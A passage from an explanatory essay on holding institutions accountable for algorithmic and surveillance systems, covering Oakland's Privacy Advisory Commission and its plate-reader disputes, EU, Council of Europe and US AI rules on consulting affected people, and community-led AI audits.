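*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

employers. For rates of 36% and 42%, *n* is about 1,030. Two of the comparisons use only half of the employers, so the whole trial would need at least 4,100. If employers in the same town or trade are likely to discuss the guidance, the regulator should assign whole towns or trades to the same group, which would require more employers still.

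The testers should return after two years to check compliance again. If compliance rises but then falls once employers have seen what became of their comments, that would support the 2017 finding that the effect of consultation depends on a responsive government. A lasting rise among employers who received only a general summary would suggest that being consulted is enough to improve compliance.

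The regulator should also record how many real applicants obtained a review and how many of those reviews corrected a mistake. Employers would find it easier to comply if the guidance allowed 60 days for a review, just as Vietnamese firms found it easier to keep their welding 15 metres from the chemicals than 20. But after 60 days, the job would usually have gone to someone else.

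## Laws and standing bodies that hold institutions to what was agreed

Employers in such a trial might offer human reviews for two years and then quietly stop. Consultation may make managers more willing to follow a rule, but the people the rule protects need not depend on that willingness alone. They can make breaches easier to detect and harder to ignore if they have information about what the institution is doing, standing (a recognised right to object) and enough power to make it respond.

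Suppose the bank has promised every rejected applicant a human review within ten working days. Applicants can hold the bank to this promise if it has to publish how long reviews take, a permanent panel of borrowers can question managers about late ones, and a regulator can order the bank to stop using the model. The panel needs the published figures to know what to ask, and managers could ignore its questions if there were no regulator with that power.

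### How Oakland got a privacy commission

In January 2016 the city council of Oakland, California, created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission, in which nine resident volunteers review the city's surveillance technology. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) traces the commission's origins to 2013, when the city quietly planned to extend a surveillance system from its port and airport to its streets. The system, called the Domain Awareness Center, would have combined number-plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition software and more than 700 cameras, including some at schools and public housing. Residents, activists and the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against it, and the council limited it to the port and airport. A citizens' committee drafted privacy rules for the centre.

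A surveillance ordinance followed in May 2018. It sets out this procedure:

1. A city department that wants a surveillance technology drafts a policy for its use and describes its likely impact.
2. The commission reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation.
3. The council considers the recommendation. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that the city will safeguard civil liberties and civil rights.
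4. The department reports every year on how it used the technology.
5. Anyone may take the city to court for breaking the ordinance.

In Oakland, the council cannot lawfully approve a technology until it has considered the commission's advice. By 2021, 25 US jurisdictions had passed similar laws. Pandey and Saxena's *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* contrasts Oakland with Allegheny County, which described community engagement as something it had done.

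At the commission's second meeting, the police publicly described for the first time the devices they had used since 2006 to locate people's phones by imitating phone masts. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement between the police and the federal immigration agency ICE, which the council later ended. In 2019 Oakland banned facial recognition.

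That year the commission also considered privacy principles for the whole city. The principles drew on guidance from a local privacy coalition, which held that accountability means more than being "a passive receptacle for feedback". CityLab (2019) reported that a lawyer from the Samuelson Clinic, a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, also spoke at a commission meeting on the principles. The community input therefore came largely from people who already worked on privacy. The coalition's statement about feedback is still a general norm.

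### Enforcing a six-month limit

The police had a more specific rule for number-plate readers, cameras that read each car's plate and record the time and place. A 2016 policy required the department to delete the records after six months, log who searched them and audit their use. An outsider could check whether the department met each requirement.

By August 2021 the police had admitted that they had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018, and that since 2019 they had kept records for two years. Their reports also showed that the FBI had access beyond the policy's limits.

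According to Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021), filed in the lawsuit that followed, the police told the commission in 2019 that 147 emails demonstrated the value of older records. They then refused to share the emails and told the commission's chair, Brian Hofer, to file a public records request. Hofer eventually received some of them. The petition alleges that most of the searches described in these emails began within 48 hours of an incident, and that only one email showed plate data helping to investigate a crime.

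In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the plate readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the missing records, but the police supplied only some. In September Hofer sued the police and the city attorney as a resident and as director of the non-profit Secure Justice, not on the commission's behalf. The city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, accepted that there had been "missteps and misunderstandings" but did not think departments were trying to thwart the commission.

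Hofer and the police chief negotiated a compromise with a council member, and the council approved it unanimously in October 2022. It restored the six-month limit and required quarterly reports, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Oakland action on license plate readers tries to balance violent crime worries*. The department also received $16,000 to upgrade its software to produce the reports, which suggests that the obstacle was partly technical. The council's decision came more than three years after Hofer's first records request and restored a limit the police had already accepted. The city settled the lawsuit in 2024.

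The commissioners were unpaid and had no lawyer or investigator. DeVries was the only city employee assigned to them, and he had other duties. Seattle's privacy programme, by comparison, had 18 staff, three of whom worked full-time on its surveillance ordinance. In Oakland, two commissioners privately asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest. When DeVries suggested a subcommittee to work with the police on the plate readers, nobody volunteered. Hofer concluded that this kind of oversight cannot work without an inspector general, whose full-time staff could examine the records directly.

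### Oakland since 2025

The next dispute concerned Flock Safety, a company that owns the cameras it installs and lets police forces search the data. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reports that Oakland's police got access to Flock cameras in 2024 through an agreement with the California Highway Patrol. In 2025 the police asked for their own two-year contract, worth $2.25 million, to keep 292 plate readers and add 40 cameras with live video.

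In October 2025 the commission voted four to two against the proposal, partly because Flock data might reach other agencies, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). In November more than 100 people signed up to speak before a council committee, most of them against the contract. The committee split two to two, which appeared to have stopped the contract. But on 16 December the full council approved the plan seven to one, as Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) reported. One of the seven had voted against it in committee.

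In November Hofer, by then the commission's former chair, sued the city again. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports the claim that the city had violated the 2024 settlement from the first day and shared plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, which state law forbids. A police lieutenant told the council committee that the department had blocked access from outside California since it began using the cameras.

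In August 2026 the city had still not signed the contract. In the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer said that nobody seemed to know why, and that the police were probably still using the cameras through the Highway Patrol. If so, neither the commission's vote against the contract nor the council's vote for it has determined how the police use the cameras. The public does know how much the cameras record, because the ordinance requires an annual report. In 2025 they recorded about 638 million plate sightings, roughly 1.7 million a day.

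Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a binding power to refuse, written into law beforehand; an oversight body independent of the police; a burden of proof on the department; and annual reporting. Their account overstates the residents' power, because only the council can refuse a technology, and the 2025 vote showed that it can overrule the commission. The commission also depends on the police for the information it needs to judge them. Residents' strongest power is probably the right to sue, but using it takes money, a lawyer and years of persistence.

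It is hard to tell whether the ordinance has made the police more compliant, because it also makes their breaches easier to find. A city without a commission might have kept plate records just as long without anyone noticing. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare deletion logs and search records in cities with and without such laws.

Stronger voter support does not solve the problem by itself. In neighbouring Berkeley, more than 84% of voters backed creating a police oversight board. Members of the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) resigned in January 2026, complaining of late information and "ongoing rollbacks of policies previously agreed to". They accepted that the city did not always have to follow their advice, but it had also reversed decisions they thought were settled.

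### What wider laws require

Oakland's ordinance covers only that city's surveillance technology. General AI laws and guidance apply much more widely but give affected people a weaker role.

| Text | Must the organisation involve affected people? | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland's surveillance ordinance | Required, through the commission's review | The council cannot lawfully approve the technology, and anyone may sue |
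| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Encouraged, but only in the preamble | Nothing, if the organisation completes the assessment without them |
| Council of Europe's HUDERIA method | Encouraged, as a main part of a voluntary method | No penalty |
| US federal guidance of 2024 | Required for AI that affects people's rights | The agency had to stop using the system unless it had a waiver or extension |
| US federal guidance of 2025 | Feedback from "end users and the public" required where appropriate; no separate duty to consult affected communities | The agency must stop or obtain a waiver, but it judges what is appropriate |

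Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The bank would therefore have to list the groups its lending model is likely to affect, the harms they might suffer, and its arrangements for human oversight and complaints. It would then have to send the results to the authority that enforces the Act.

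Article 27 does not require the bank to consult borrowers. The preamble says only that organisations could, where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Skipping the whole assessment would break the law, but the Act as passed in 2024 does not list Article 27 among the duties that carry its standard fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so the penalty depends on national rules. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act may complain to the authority, but failing to consult borrowers is not in itself a breach.

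These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028.

HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, gives affected people a larger role. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. An organisation first analyses the system's context and identifies the people it could affect. It then decides how to involve them, judges how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm is, and plans how to prevent or remedy it. Affected people can influence which harms the organisation counts as serious. But the method is guidance,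 and organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. The Council's treaty on AI binds countries that ratify it, but requires them only to ensure that risk assessments consider affected people's views "where appropriate".

US federal agencies had a firmer duty for about a year. In March 2024 the White House budget office, in memorandum M-24-10, told them to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect people's rights, and to use the feedback in their decisions. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not meet the memorandum's minimum practices by December 2024, unless they obtained an extension or their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

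Memorandum M-25-21 replaced this guidance in April 2025. It tells agencies to seek feedback from end users and the public. In a benefits office, the "end user" may be the caseworker who reads a score. Claimants count as members of the public, but an agency can satisfy the new wording without seeking out the people its system affects most. Neither memorandum applied to local bodies such as Allegheny County.

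### Audits led by communities

An assessment before launch cannot show whether a bank still keeps its promise two years later, after it has updated its model and replaced half its staff. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes how affected people can test a system from outside. Their organisation, the Eticas Foundation, divides an audit into nine steps, from choosing a system to recommending changes. Community members help decide what to investigate, explain how the system behaves in practice, collect data and interpret the results.

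Community members' role in an audit varies with the method. They have the most control when they help design an experiment and then use the system under set conditions. They can also donate records of their ordinary use, and in the EU they can demand their personal data from the company. When auditors examine code, community members can do little more than advise and observe, so the label "community-led" can overstate their role.

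In Catalonia, Eticas worked with Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, to audit RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Interviews showed that prisoners were the least aware of the system and that prison workers did not feel able to contradict its estimates. A rule letting staff overrule a score would have little effect in such a prison, but an auditor who read only the rule might conclude that the prison had human oversight.

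Community organisations can also supply information that nobody else has and help auditors recruit participants. An audit of whether ride-hailing apps give Roma neighbourhoods worse prices or service relied on a Roma organisation's data about where the settlements are, because official records are lacking. The same data could help someone target the settlements, so auditors have to control access to it. An organisation for people with Down syndrome recruited participants who already trusted it for an audit of a Spanish insurance tool that estimated people's age, smoking status and body mass index from their faces.

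Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe their own method. They do not compare these audits with conventional ones or show that any of the three led a company or prison service to change its system. But the examples show that communities can provide evidence outsiders would struggle to get.

An audit of the bank could start from its exact promise of a human review within ten working days. Rejected applicants would request reviews and record the dates of the replies. If all of *n* reviews arrived on time, the 95% upper limit for the true share of late reviews would be roughly

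3 ÷ *n*

With 60 reviews, the limit is 5%. If six of the 60 were late, the true share could be from about 4% to 20%. These figures assume the 60 are a random sample of requests, but volunteers may have had unusual difficulties with the bank.

Reviews done on time could still be worthless if staff just repeat the model's answer. The auditors should ask applicants whether the reviewer considered what they had said, and check how often reviews change a decision. The bank should also agree beforehand what it will do if it fails the audit, because otherwise applicants will have evidence of a broken promise but no way to enforce it.

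### The costs of making engagement compulsory

A mandatory review takes time, and if the technology works, people may suffer during the delay. Oakland's police say that plate readers have helped them find missing people and arrest murder suspects. But the council approved the Flock contract only about two months after the commission voted on it, and the city then left the contract unsigned for at least eight months without explaining why. In the earlier dispute, the department caused much of the delay by failing to supply records. A deadline for the reviewers is reasonable if it is counted only from when they have the documents they need.

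Organised groups may also dominate. Opponents of the Flock contract cite more than 200 speakers and a letter from over 40 organisations in Action Network's *Tell City Council*. Flock Safety's own account, *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025), credits a coalition that included Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Neither list shows what most residents wanted. In 2021 most commissioners had professional experience of privacy or technology, and one worked for Facebook. People with this background can question a police department effectively but may have little experience of being stopped by its officers. A city could reserve some seats for people in heavily policed neighbourhoods and fill others by lottery.

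Hofer chaired the commission and also sued the police, so they may have seen him as an opponent who had already made up his mind. Pressing for the records took a lawsuit, but an independent lawyer for the commission could have pursued them without putting its chair in that position.

Emergency exceptions are necessary because police can't wait for a commission to meet during a kidnapping. Detroit's ordinance lets the police decide what counts as an emergency. Oakland's requires a good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury, or that related evidence is about to be destroyed, and the police must report each use afterwards. Even this definition leaves room for dispute. Secure Justice's petition challenges two drone flights in 2020, one during a search planned in advance and the other during a hunt for a missing 12-year-old girl, which many people would call an emergency. The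 petition also alleges that neither report reached the council. That would be a more serious problem, because an exception is hard to control if nobody reviews its use.

Compulsory review can also become routine. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes draft minutes of a meeting on 4 June, attended by five commissioners, the minimum for a quorum. They unanimously approved six annual reports on surveillance and other technologies, finding in each case that the benefits outweighed the costs and that the city had safeguarded civil liberties. The minutes record no discussion of four of the reports, including those on drones and infrared cameras. The commissioners may have read these reports carefully beforehand, but the minutes don't show whether they did.

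They did discuss the report on plate readers, and supported letting the police share plate data with two other city departments in illegal dumping cases, but asked for evidence next year on whether the sharing had helped. The commission's July agenda also included allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had gained unlawful access to the Flock data. Even a depleted commission can therefore make a problem public.

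Pandey and Saxena recommend paying for independent review and making continued use of a system conditional on an annual check. With a paid investigator, Oakland's commission could examine one or two reports in depth each year and compare them with the original logs. It should choose them only after all departments have reported, so that no department knows in advance whether the commission will check its figures.
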